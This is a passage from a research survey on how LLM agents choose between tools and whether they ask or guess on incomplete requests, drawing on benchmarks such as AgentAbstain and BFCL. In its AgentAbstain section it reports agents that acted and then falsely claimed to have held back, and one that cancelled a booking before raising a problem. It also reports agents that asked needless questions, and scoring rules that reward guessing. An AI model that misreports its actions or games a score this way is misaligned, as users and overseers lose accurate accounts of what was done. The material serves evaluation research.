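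The newer results conflict with those of *BiasBusters* on parameters. Li and colleagues changed one part of the entry at a time and found that the parameters had the largest and most consistent effect, while tool names rarely mattered. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the five models chose it only 1–10% of the time. When it used `receiver`, they chose it 35–51% of the time.

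The likely reason is that `recipient_id` suggests an account number, and the user had given an email address. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the drop, which supports this reading. The choice probably depended on whether the models could fill in the tool's fields with what the user had given them. Tools that open a pull request, a proposal to change shared code, produced a similar result. The models favoured separate fields for the owner and the repository when the request gave them separately. When the request gave them as a single path, that preference weakened in four models and reversed in the fifth.

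The two studies also changed different things. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that describes the parameters, in entries whose main descriptions already differed. Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure but kept the descriptions identical, so the models had few other differences to choose by. Both results can be true, because descriptions seem to matter most when they vary, and parameters can decide the choice when everything else is the same. In a real tool list, everything varies at once. When Li and colleagues changed all four parts together for the email task, parameters still had the largest effect in four of the five models, although the estimates for Claude were imprecise.

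### What training contributes

A model might also favour a service because the service appeared often in its training data. To test this, Blankenstein and colleagues chose a language-identification service that Qwen3-8B almost never called. They used another model to generate about 3.5 million tokens of articles, guides and release notes that repeatedly mentioned the service, then trained Qwen3-8B on this text.

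The service's share of the calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the extra training and stood at 12.8% at the end. The final share was about twenty times the original, but well below the 20% that an even split would give. Most of the gain came early, so more of the same text would probably have added little.

The experiment shows that exposure can change a choice, at least for one small model and one service. It doesn't show how much of the bias in other models comes from their original training data, because outside researchers don't know how often each service appears in it. Familiarity may also affect other choices that agents make. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that agents favour products, hotels and papers from certain websites, and that the preference weakens when the agent can't see the source.

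### Choosing at random among suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a two-step remedy. First, a small model reads the request and the tool list and returns every tool that could do the job. Then a program picks one of those at random and passes only that tool to the main model, which still writes the arguments but no longer chooses between providers.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the main model, this lowered the combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. Service bias fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079. One weather service still got fewer calls than the others. The researchers suggest that the main model had trouble using it correctly even when it was the only tool available, which would mean the group's services weren't equally easy to use.

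The first step almost never lets a wrong tool through, but it misses some suitable ones. The researchers tested it on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. The small model, Qwen3 14B, found 88.6% of the suitable tools, and 99.6% of the tools it returned were suitable. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of the requests.

The omissions matter most when there are only two suitable tools. In 137 of the 300 such requests, the small model left one out, so the program had nothing to choose between. If the small model tended to leave out the same tool, the bias would have moved from the main model to the filter. The lower scores for GPT-4.1 mini suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in the ten test groups, but those groups had five suitable services each.

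Shuffling the list takes less computation because it needs no second model. If a model always chooses the first tool, shuffling gives each provider an equal chance. This would help most with a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which has a strong position bias and a comparatively weak service bias. It would help little when a model tends to choose a particular service wherever it appears. For a developer who controls the list, the simplest solution is often to test the equivalent services and include only the best one, since random choice would keep sending some users to slower or less accurate services.

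Random choice also makes no use of the main model's ability to tell tools apart. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted look-alike tools with flaws such as outdated data or exaggerated claims. On average, 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls in a task went to these tools, compared with 17.8% for GPT-5.2 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. If a filter passed both a real tool and its look-alike, a random draw would pick the look-alike half the time, far more often than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

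The remedy fails when the tools serve different goals. In the Apple request, a filter could reasonably return the share price, the note, the news and the search, and a random draw would pick the right one a quarter of the time. If the user has just been discussing their shares, the share price might be 70% likely to be what they want. A model that uses this context would then be right 70% of the time, while the random draw would still be right only 25% of the time. The main model also can't ask the user a useful question, because it receives only the tool that was drawn.

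Choosing at random does more harm when one of the tools takes an action that nobody can undo. In the earlier example about replying to Dana, sending the email had an expected loss of 8 and saving a draft 0.6. Choosing at random between them has an expected loss of 4.3, about seven times that of saving the draft. A filter that checks only whether each tool could handle the request will let both through. Before a program chooses at random, it needs to check that the user would be equally happy with any of the results.

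## Benchmarks that test whether models ask or guess

To test whether a model asks or guesses, researchers need requests they know are incomplete. They usually take a complete task and remove or blur one detail. For example, "Buy 100 Apple shares at $150" might become "Buy 100 shares at $150". If the model places an order without asking, it has guessed the company.

A good benchmark includes a complete and an incomplete version of each task. If every request were incomplete, a model that always asked would get a perfect score and be useless in practice. With both versions, a model does well only if it can tell them apart, acting on the complete request and asking before it acts on the incomplete one.

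Researchers also have to decide what happens when the model asks a question. The simplest design ends the test there and judges the question as the model's final reply. A scripted user replies with the next prepared line, whatever the model asked. A second language model that knows the missing detail can play the user and answer the question, although it may be more patient and better informed than a person would be.

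Researchers can score whether the model asked, whether it took an action, or whether the task ended with the right result. Checking only the result is easy to automate, but it doesn't distinguish a model that understood the request from one that guessed correctly.

### What the model has to guess

Most of these benchmarks test missing details or unclear goals, not the choice between tools. Only one of the eight categories in *AgentAbstain*, with 30 of its 263 task pairs, contains requests that could call for different actions. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) studies part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely cited ranking of how well models use tools. The incomplete requests in that part lack either a value or a tool. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gives data-science agents tasks with an unclear goal.

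| Tests | What the researchers change | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentAbstain*, missing parameter (39 pairs) | They drop a detail such as a booking code | The argument |
| *AgentAbstain*, ambiguous action (30 pairs) | They replace a clear instruction with a vague one | The action, and so often the tool |
| BFCL, missing value (107 pairs) | They drop a value such as a share symbol | The argument |
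| BFCL, missing tool (116 pairs) | They take a tool off the list | Whether the remaining tools can do the job |
| Stoisser and colleagues, target (51 pairs) | They hide which column to predict | The goal |
| Stoisser and colleagues, metric (61 pairs) | They hide how the result will be scored | The goal |

Taking a tool off the list doesn't make the request ambiguous. If a user asks an assistant to lock the car doors and the locking tool is missing, the model has to detect that no tool on the list can lock them.

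Earlier benchmarks also focused on missing information. Requests in Noisy-ToolBench either lack details or can't be carried out with the available tools. According to *AgentAbstain*, agents tested on that benchmark made up arguments instead of asking for them. This is useful evidence about guessing, but a model that invents a booking code might still choose well between two tools.

### Requests that could mean different actions

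In one of the 30 ambiguous-action pairs in *AgentAbstain*, the complete request is to update the songs listed in a draft email and save the draft without sending it. The ambiguous version is to "finalize" the draft, which could mean saving or sending it. In another example, "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists.

Only 15 of the 30 pairs contain requests to change something, so the evidence about choosing between actions comes from very few tasks. The other 15 contain requests for a report or an analysis, where different readings lead to different answers. Human reviewers also agreed slightly less often on whether tasks in this category were well designed, which is understandable because people can disagree about how clear a word like "finalize" is.

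The benchmark combines two checks. A program searches the log for the actions that the request could mean, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the final reply asks, declines or points out the problem. On an ambiguous request for an action, the model passes only if it takes none of those actions and explains why it stopped. Without an explanation, the user wouldn't know what to do next.

The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the model passes both versions. A model that always acts or always asks scores zero. If a model ignores the request and acts with probability p, it passes both versions with probability p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, so random behaviour can't score above 25% on average.

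Across all eight categories, the 17 models scored between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for first at 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back.

The models did worse when the action was ambiguous, averaging 39% paired accuracy, compared with 51% when a parameter was missing. GLM-5, an open model, scored highest at 53%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 33%. The ranking within this category means little because each pair counts for more than three percentage points and each model tried each task only once. The average is more informative because it covers all 17 models.

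A missing parameter may be easier to notice because it leaves an empty field in the tool call, such as a required booking code that the user hasn't given. "Finalize" leaves no empty field, since the model can write a complete and valid call for either saving or sending. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation directly, but it would also apply to the Apple request, where every plausible tool can take "Apple" or its share symbol as an argument.

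The models were no more careful when their actions could change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that called for an action and 61.8% of tasks that called only for a report. A model that followed the ask-or-act rule would be more cautious with actions.

Across all the tasks in *AgentAbstain* that called for restraint, models carried on without mentioning the problem in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't explain why. In 2.6%, or 115 runs, they went ahead and then claimed to have held back. A user might believe such a claim and never check what happened, so this rare failure may do the most damage.

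The timing of a question matters as well. In one task with contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing booking before pointing out the contradiction. A benchmark that scored only whether the final message contained a question would count this as good behaviour, even though the user no longer had a flight.

Models that perform tasks better aren't reliably better at judging when to hold back. Newer Claude models correctly held back more often than their predecessors by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22. Within the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models got better at acting and worse at holding back. A model that passed the complete version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the paired version that required holding back (the average correlation was −0.10).

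### How a good result can hide a guess

Stoisser and colleagues examined what happens when an agent produces a working result for the wrong goal. One of their tasks originally asked for a forecast of hourly bicycle rentals and gave past rentals in a column called `count`. They renamed this column `val_1`, added a false alternative called `val_2`, and asked the agent to predict the "value". They also removed other column names that might have revealed which column was meant.

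The researchers tried to make the false column as plausible as the real one. The false column contained the same values in a different order, and they adjusted it so that a model could predict both columns about equally well from the rest of the data. When language models tried to pick out the real column, they were right in 55–63% of tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing with 51 tasks.

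When five agents worked on the ambiguous tasks with no way to ask questions, they built a model for the wrong target in 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 63% (GPT-5.4) of cases. A random choice between the two possible target columns would be wrong half the time, so these rates don't show poor reasoning about which column was right. More importantly, the agents could have stated their assumption but almost never did. At most 4% of any agent's final answers presented the choice as something the user could change.

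Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64% of its runs on these tasks, but it never presented its choice to the user as an assumption they could correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the ambiguity in only 2% of runs. Better ambiguity detection would therefore help some models more than others, because a model also has to tell the user about the ambiguity it detects.

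In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash interpreted the two columns as rentals by casual and registered customers, added them and predicted the total. Its submission was valid but scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 when the goal was clear. Someone who saw only the lower score would probably think the agent had built a weaker forecasting model. When the agent could ask one question, it found out which column to predict and scored 0.937 again.

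On average, too, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on the complete tasks, 0.32 on the ambiguous ones and 0.52 when it could ask. The share of tasks in which it predicted the wrong target fell from 63% to 24%. These gains are a best case, because a second language model that had been given the correct target answered the question truthfully. A colleague who had requested the forecast might not know which column was which.

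The second set of tasks kept the data and the target but removed the scoring rule. In one, the agent had to predict whether an aerial photograph showed a cactus, without knowing whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. Across the five agents, 5–18% of runs produced a reasonable model for the wrong scoring rule. In another 8–49%, the agent made no serious attempt, for example by submitting the same prediction for every case. Asking a question nearly eliminated models built for the wrong rule, but agents often still made no serious attempt, so some of their failures had little to do with the missing rule.

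*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji et al., 2026) studied vague instructions for operating and updating software systems. Liu and Han cite that paper and the data-science tests as evidence that agents given an incomplete task tend to guess instead of fail. A benchmark that checks only whether the task succeeded cannot detect the guesses that happen to be right.

In FAIL-TaLMs, a benchmark from March 2025, GPT-4o solved 33% of the underspecified cases by guessing. In EgoUseBench, a later benchmark, reviewers examined 78 successful runs on tasks that needed clarification and found the ambiguity still unresolved in 69. Those tasks were ambiguous about which item the user meant, not which tool to use, so the figure can't serve as an estimate for tool choice.

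Tests with tools would have the same scoring problem, however. If a test accepts only the share price for the Apple request, a model that picks randomly among the four plausible tools will pass a quarter of the time. Repeating the same request with the news or the note as the intended answer would expose the guess.

### Scores that reward action

The choice of scoring rule can make guessing the best strategy. Suppose a correct call earns one point, a question earns nothing and a wrong call loses k points. If the model is right with probability p, acting earns p − k(1 − p) on average, so it beats asking whenever

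p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong calls carry no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should guess when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of four points, when it is more than 80% sure. If a simulated user answers every question, the model can instead gain by asking every time, unless the benchmark also includes complete requests and penalises questions about them.

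Liu and Han found a less obvious version of this problem in BFCL's multi-turn tests, which contain 800 conversations in four categories of 200. In two of the categories, BFCL's developers removed a value or a tool from one turn and specified that the model should ask or reply in words without calling a tool. But the scoring program skips that turn, so it doesn't check whether the model asked or called a tool.

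The scripted user then supplies the missing value or tool on the next turn whether or not the model asked, so the model gains nothing by asking. The script can't answer any further questions. If the model asks again when the program requires a tool call, the whole conversation fails, even if the model did everything correctly up to that point.

BFCL's developers began checking the turn with missing information on 31 October 2024, but removed the check eight days later, explaining that they would instead assess whether the model performed correctly once it had the information. That is reasonable to test, but it doesn't measure whether the model asks for missing information.

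A wrong or premature action can still affect the score on a later turn. In one conversation, the user asks for 100 shares at $150 without naming a company, and the script supplies Apple's symbol on the next turn. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple and bought the shares immediately. It failed because it made no call on the next turn, when the scoring program required the order. With a prompt urging it to act, GPT-5.4 tried to buy a share with the symbol PROM. The simulated exchange rejected that order, and GPT-5.4 passed by placing the right one on the next turn.

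To test whether models act on incomplete requests, Liu and Han matched each incomplete turn with its complete version elsewhere in BFCL. They kept 223 pairs in which the complete request called for an action that changes something, such as placing an order or moving a file. For each pair, they checked whether the model attempted any such action. Lookups didn't count, so a model could check an account balance before asking which shares to buy.

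Their score, decision accuracy, is the average of two rates:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete turns with an action + share of incomplete turns without one)

A model that always acts scores 100% on the complete turns and 0% on the incomplete ones, for an average of 50%. A model that never acts also averages 50%. GPT-5.4 acted on 83.4% of the complete turns and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for an average of 80.7%.

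| Model | Official score on the incomplete conversations | Acted when complete | Held back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
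| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

Under the new score, GPT-5.4 moves from sixth to first, and Qwen3.6-27B drops from first to fifth. But the differences near the top are small. GPT-5.4 stayed first in 78% of the researchers' resampled sets of conversations, and the next four models are within 1.4 points of one another. The table is some evidence that GPT-5.4 has the best judgement, but better evidence that the official score measures something other than judgement.

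Decision accuracy is also more lenient than the paired accuracy in *AgentAbstain*, because it gives a model credit for passing only one half of a pair. If GPT-5.4's decisions on the two halves were independent, it would pass both about 65% of the time (0.834 × 0.780). The two benchmarks' headline scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

A model can hold back and still mislead the user. Liu and Han used a language model to classify the replies in which the seven models held back. It classified 86.5% as asking for the missing value or reporting that the tool was unavailable, and 5% as written as if the work were done or the value were known. Decision accuracy counts that 5% as correct restraint.

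The researchers also added an instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act immediately when it had enough information, and never to ask or refuse. The model then acted on more of the complete turns (97.8%, up from 83.4%) but held back on fewer of the incomplete ones (65.9%, down from 78.0%). Decision accuracy changed by 1.1 points, within the margin of error. The official score rose by 13.5 points in the missing-value category, 16.0 in the missing-tool category and 23.5 on the complete conversations.

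The researchers' closer look at the conversations suggests that GPT-5.4 did not earn those points by guessing. In about 55% of the 83 conversations that went from failing to passing, the model had previously asked its question, received the information and then stopped acting on a later turn. With the new instruction, it continued to act. The researchers also read ten conversations line by line, and none passed because the model had guessed the missing value.

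A model developer who wanted a higher BFCL score would still have a reason to use such an instruction. It would make the model more persistent, which raises the official score and which users may like. It would also make the model more willing to act without the information it needs, which the score largely doesn't measure.

The researchers tried the opposite with Gemma 4 31B, telling it to ask before acting on an incomplete request. Its decision accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but its official score stayed almost the same in the missing-value category and fell in the other three, although the five-point drop in the missing-tool category could be due to chance.

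### Needless questions

A model that asks about everything would do well on incomplete requests, so a benchmark also needs to measure how often the model asks when nothing is missing. Stoisser and colleagues did this with two prompts. The permissive prompt told agents they could ask one question or write "NONE". The conservative prompt added that they should ask only if they couldn't solve the task with what they had, and that needless questions would be penalized.

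The first figure in each cell of the table is the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked for clarification. The second is the share of fully specified tasks on which it asked. Ideal behaviour would be 100% and 0%.

| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
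| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

With the permissive prompt, most agents asked almost regardless of whether the task was clear. The conservative prompt nearly eliminated needless questions, and on the target tasks both Gemini models still asked when they should have. On the metric tasks with the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 70% of the ambiguous cases, while the other four agents asked in 16% or fewer. A developer who tuned the prompt on one kind of ambiguity could easily get a model that rarely asks about another.

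Claude Haiku 4.5 asked needless questions about style on 88% of the complete target tasks. On 85% of the complete metric tasks, Gemini 3 Flash asked for something outside the scope of a clarification, such as advice on how to build its model. A benchmark that only counted questions on ambiguous tasks would also give credit for questions like these, so researchers need to check what the model asked as well.

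The agents received an immediate answer to each question, and waiting for it didn't count toward their time limit. The benchmark therefore measures how often they asked unnecessarily, but not how much this would have delayed or annoyed a person.

BFCL offers a rougher measure of excessive caution. On complete turns, the seven models failed to attempt the requested action between 2% and 17% of the time. GPT-5.4's restraint on incomplete turns came with a rate at the upper end of that range. Not all of these cases were needless questions, since a model might also have refused or only looked something up. Results on the complete tasks in *AgentAbstain* are similarly uncertain, because a failure could mean that the model asked needlessly or that it tried to act and failed.

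### When acting is reasonable

A request can look incomplete even when the model has enough information to act. When Liu and Han checked 231 of BFCL's pairs by hand, they removed eight because acting on the supposedly incomplete version was correct. In several, the user had given the "missing" value earlier in the conversation. In two, the value was the user's ID, which the model didn't need because the user had logged in. A benchmark that penalised action in these cases would reward models for ignoring context.

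A missing tool doesn't always prevent the model from doing the job either. If the tool for moving files is unavailable, the model can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. Liu and Han replayed the missing-tool turns where a model had acted and its earlier steps had left everything as expected. Depending on the model, 14–24% of these actions produced the same result as the missing tool would have. Those actions still count as mistakes under BFCL's task definition, though most users would be satisfied with the result.

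In another 27 pairs, the model could safely do part of what the user wanted. For example, if a user asks it to lock the car doors and apply the parking brake, but it has no tool for locking the doors, it should still apply the brake. When the researchers gave credit for such partial actions and for successful workarounds, every model's decision accuracy rose by three to five points. GPT-5.4 stayed first at 83.6%, but Qwen3.8-Max and Gemma 4 31B were within 1.5 points of it.

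The email task in *AgentAbstain* is similarly strict. As in the example of replying to Dana, an assistant that saved the draft and offered to send it might serve the user better than one that asked a question. It would still fail the task, because the benchmark forbids both saving and sending the draft until the user clarifies the request, and scores the two the same.

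## Redirecting the choice with prompts, tool lists and training

A developer who wants a model to guess less can start by changing the prompt, which takes minutes. Rewriting or filtering the tool list takes more work, and training changes the model itself. Researchers have tried all three, although several of their tests use requests that lack a detail rather than requests that fit several tools.

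### Telling the model to ask

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models a tool called `ask_user` for putting questions to a simulated user. They also added an instruction to each task, warning the model that critical information might be missing, telling it to use the tool to ask for that information, and mentioning that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Each model then ran 100 sessions of simulated office work, based on seven tasks from LHAW, an existing benchmark of incomplete requests.

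Even with this encouragement, GPT-5.2 asked a question in only 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work, and Claude 50%. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is odd because every task lacked some detail and the model asked in about half of the sessions, although some of the missing details turned out not to matter.

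The sessions don't show whether asking helped. Claude succeeded in 11% of them and GPT-5.2 in 3%, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't run the same sessions without `ask_user`. The tasks were also very hard. The models succeeded at least once in three attempts on only 20% of office tasks with an unclear goal, even when they had the complete request from the start.

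A separate experiment better shows how much an answer helps. The researchers removed `ask_user` and supplied the missing detail themselves at a chosen point, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They set that point as a share of the steps the model usually needed with the complete request. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests tool use on real servers, and SWE-Bench Pro tests software repairs.

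| When the model got the detail | Unclear goal, MCP-Atlas | Missing data source, MCP-Atlas | Unclear goal, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal early nearly doubled the success rate, but clarifying it late made no difference. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but the three models produced JSON, which is meant for software. When told halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of them had to discard three to five steps of work. By the 90% mark, all three had finished in the wrong format.

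On SWE-Bench Pro, a late answer about the goal still raised success from 46% to 71% or more, which contradicts the abstract's statement that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The columns cover only 18 to 28 cases each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Ambiguity between tools is most like an unclear goal, so the model should ask about it early. The Apple request may take only one call, so the model has to ask before making it. Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents settle the goal within their first few steps, but they didn't test an instruction to do so.

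A prompt can also discourage questions. Stoisser and colleagues' conservative prompt and Liu and Han's instruction never to ask reduced needless caution, but made models less careful when something was missing. These results suggest that a general instruction mostly changes how readily a model asks, without making it much better at recognizing when a question is needed.

### Rewriting confusable descriptions

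In *BiasBusters*, tool descriptions had a large effect on which equivalent service a model chose, so rewriting them might also help a model tell different tools apart. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) automates this rewriting. In one example, the tools `get_all_countries` and `get_countries_list` have overlapping descriptions, and the model wrongly picks `get_all_countries` for a request about investment analysis. The rewritten descriptions direct general requests to `get_all_countries` and anything to do with investing or markets to `get_countries_list`.

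The method starts from requests labelled with the correct call. An agent attempts a small batch of them, and a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads the mistakes and proposes edits to the general instructions and the descriptions of the tools involved. If the edits improve the score on that batch, the system tries them on a separate set of requests and keeps the version that does best there. Rules that many tools share, such as how to write a date, move into the general instructions. The tools keep their names and parameters, so the developer doesn't have to change any other software.

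Ghoshal and colleagues compared JTPRO with the original text and with GEPA, an existing method that improves only the general instructions. On the ToolACE benchmark, expanded to about 1,000 tools, GPT-5 chose the right tool 67.7% of the time with the original text, 75.1% with GEPA and 78.7% with JTPRO. GEPA therefore achieved about two thirds of JTPRO's gain without changing the tool descriptions. With about 500 tools, the figures were 73.0%, 77.2% and 82.3%, so GEPA achieved less than half of the gain. In that test JTPRO changed only 55 descriptions, or 11%, which suggests that a few easily confused tools cause many of the errors. There were 121 test requests, so a gap of three or four points represents only four or five requests.

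Rewriting the descriptions improved tool choice less when the model rarely confused the tools. On a set of 124 business tools, GPT-5 already chose correctly 94% of the time. JTPRO raised this to 96–97%, slightly less than GEPA's 97–98%, but it led to more calls with the right arguments.

Every request in these tests has a labelled answer, so the researchers couldn't measure whether a model should have asked for clarification. Better descriptions help most when tools differ but their existing descriptions sound nearly the same. When the user's intention is unclear, the method can only teach the model the interpretation most common in the labels. If most of the labelled requests to "keep track of" a company called for a share price, the new description might lead the model to fetch one. A user who wanted a reminder would then get the wrong tool more often than before.

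### Showing only the tool needed next

Another approach is to hide tools until the task needs them. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes each tool by the information it requires and the result it produces. A program then searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from what the agent knows to the user's goal, and shows the model only the next tool in that sequence.

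Suppose a user asks an assistant to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. `update_event` needs the event's ID, which the user hasn't given, but `search_events` can find it. The program therefore shows the model only `search_events` at first. Once the search has returned the ID, it shows only `update_event`. It never shows the tools for creating and deleting events, although they also deal with calendars.

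The researchers tested this on 102 tasks with 100 tools and four models. With every tool visible, the models completed 83% of the tasks and made 1.25 wrong calls per task. With the filter, they completed 99% and made 0.01 wrong calls per task, while using about a tenth as much text. A short list doesn't help by itself. When the researchers showed only the five tools whose text shared the most words with the task, the models completed 61% of the tasks, because some of the tools they needed were missing or were listed with other plausible tools.

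Stronger models had less room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible, while the older, smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 48% to 94%.

The tasks are synthetic: the researchers wrote the requests, the tools and the tools' results, and they accepted only one sequence of calls per task. The filter received the correct goal and an exact account of what each tool does, and it left the model with a single tool to call. The near-absence of wrong calls therefore mostly shows that the filter found the sequence the researchers intended. It doesn't show that the models got better at choosing. The method also needs the goal at the start, which an ambiguous request leaves unclear.

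### Inferring the goal before filtering

*GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) deals with this by adding a step before the filter runs. The system lists the user's possible goals and gives each a confidence score. For "take care of this email", the candidates include a summary, a draft reply, a sent reply and an archived message. Each goal is a state that the tools can bring about, such as `draft_created`.

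The system then decides whether the request is clear enough. In its simplest form, with p₁ as the highest score and p₂ as the second highest, it asks the user a question when

p₁ < τ or p₁ − p₂ < δ

τ is the lowest score the system will accept for its best guess, and δ is the smallest acceptable lead over the runner-up. Suppose τ is 0.6 and δ is 0.2, and the system gives the draft 0.45, the summary 0.35, archiving 0.15 and sending 0.05. The draft's score is below τ, and its lead of 0.1 is below δ. Either shortfall alone would make the system ask a question.

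The system treats the clarifying question as a tool that turns an ambiguous goal into a specified one, and it shows the model only this tool while the goal is ambiguous. If the user replies "Draft an answer", the goal becomes `draft_created` and the filter works as before. It might show a tool that reads the email, then one that creates a draft. The tool for sending email stays hidden throughout.

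The scores are for goals rather than tools, so two equivalent weather services wouldn't trigger a question, since both lead to the same forecast. But fixed thresholds don't account for how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suresh Babu and Shukla also describe a version that requires more confidence before it shows tools that send, delete or share something, which is closer to the rule of comparing expected losses.

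They tested the system on 120 tasks with 32 tools and seven models. This benchmark is also synthetic, and a question in it reliably produces the missing information. The results for the 40 ambiguous tasks were:

| What the model could see | Tasks completed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 tools | 71.4% | 51.8% |
| The next tool for the goal with the highest score | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| The next tool for the goal whose description best matched the request | 50.0% | 12.5% |
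| A question or the next tool (GIST-CMTF) | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| The next tool for the correct goal | 99.3% | 0% |

GIST-CMTF asked for clarification in nearly every ambiguous case, and a system that always asked would presumably have done just as well on these 40 tasks. The 40 clear requests are a better test of whether it asks only when necessary. It asked needlessly in 16.8% of those runs and completed 94.6% of the tasks, compared with 98.9% for the filter that picked the best-matching goal and never asked.

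Some caution is needed with the figures for models that could see every tool. These models completed only 30% of the tasks with clear requests, less than half their rate on the ambiguous ones. Misunderstood requests can't easily explain this gap. The benchmark ends a run when the model takes an incorrect path, so some of these failures may come from strict rules about the order of calls.

### How filtering can hide the choice

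In the second and third rows of the table, a filter guesses which tools an ambiguous request needs before the main model sees any. If it treats "take care of this email" as a request to archive it, the model gets the archiving tool and uses it correctly. Asking the user a question is also a tool in this benchmark, so the filter can remove it too. The models asked far fewer questions with filtered lists than with the full list.

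This mistake is hard to find afterward. A log of the model's input and output would contain one suitable tool and one valid call, with no sign that the request had other readings. To trace the error, a developer would need a record of the goals that the filter rejected. Keeping a tool for clarifying questions on every filtered list would let the model check the user's intent, though it may not detect the ambiguity once the other tools have been removed.

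Guessing the goal hurt the strongest model most. Over all 120 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% with every tool visible, but only 88.3% when the filter used the highest-scoring goal and 83.3% when it used the best-matching one. Amazon's Nova Pro improved from 30.8% with every tool visible to 80.0% and 83.3% with the same filters. A filter that guesses can therefore help a model that struggles with a long list, but it takes away a better model's chance to notice that the request is unclear. GIST-CMTF raised Opus 4.8 to 100%, only three more tasks than it completed without a filter.

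The paper records no wrong goals when all the tools were visible. This is probably because that set-up doesn't involve committing to a named goal, so the completion rates are a fairer comparison.

### Rewarding useful questions

Training can change a model's behavior without any special instruction. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different responses, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The result depends heavily on the scoring criteria.

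Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to answer questions with missing details. They took exam questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, removed or blurred important facts, and kept a checklist of what was missing. A medical question might lose the patient's age and history of diabetes, for instance. A larger model played the user, revealed only what the small model asked about, and assigned these rewards:

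| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of it | 1.0 |
| Gives the correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

On new questions with missing details, training raised the model's accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. A prompting method called First Ask Then Answer, which has a model ask the user a set of questions before answering, reached 49.1% on the first measure and 50.3% on the second. Prompting therefore achieved a good part of what training did on these tests. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Gulati and colleagues compared their prompts with steering, so their results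 don't show whether changing the hidden state would work better than an instruction on the same ambiguous requests.

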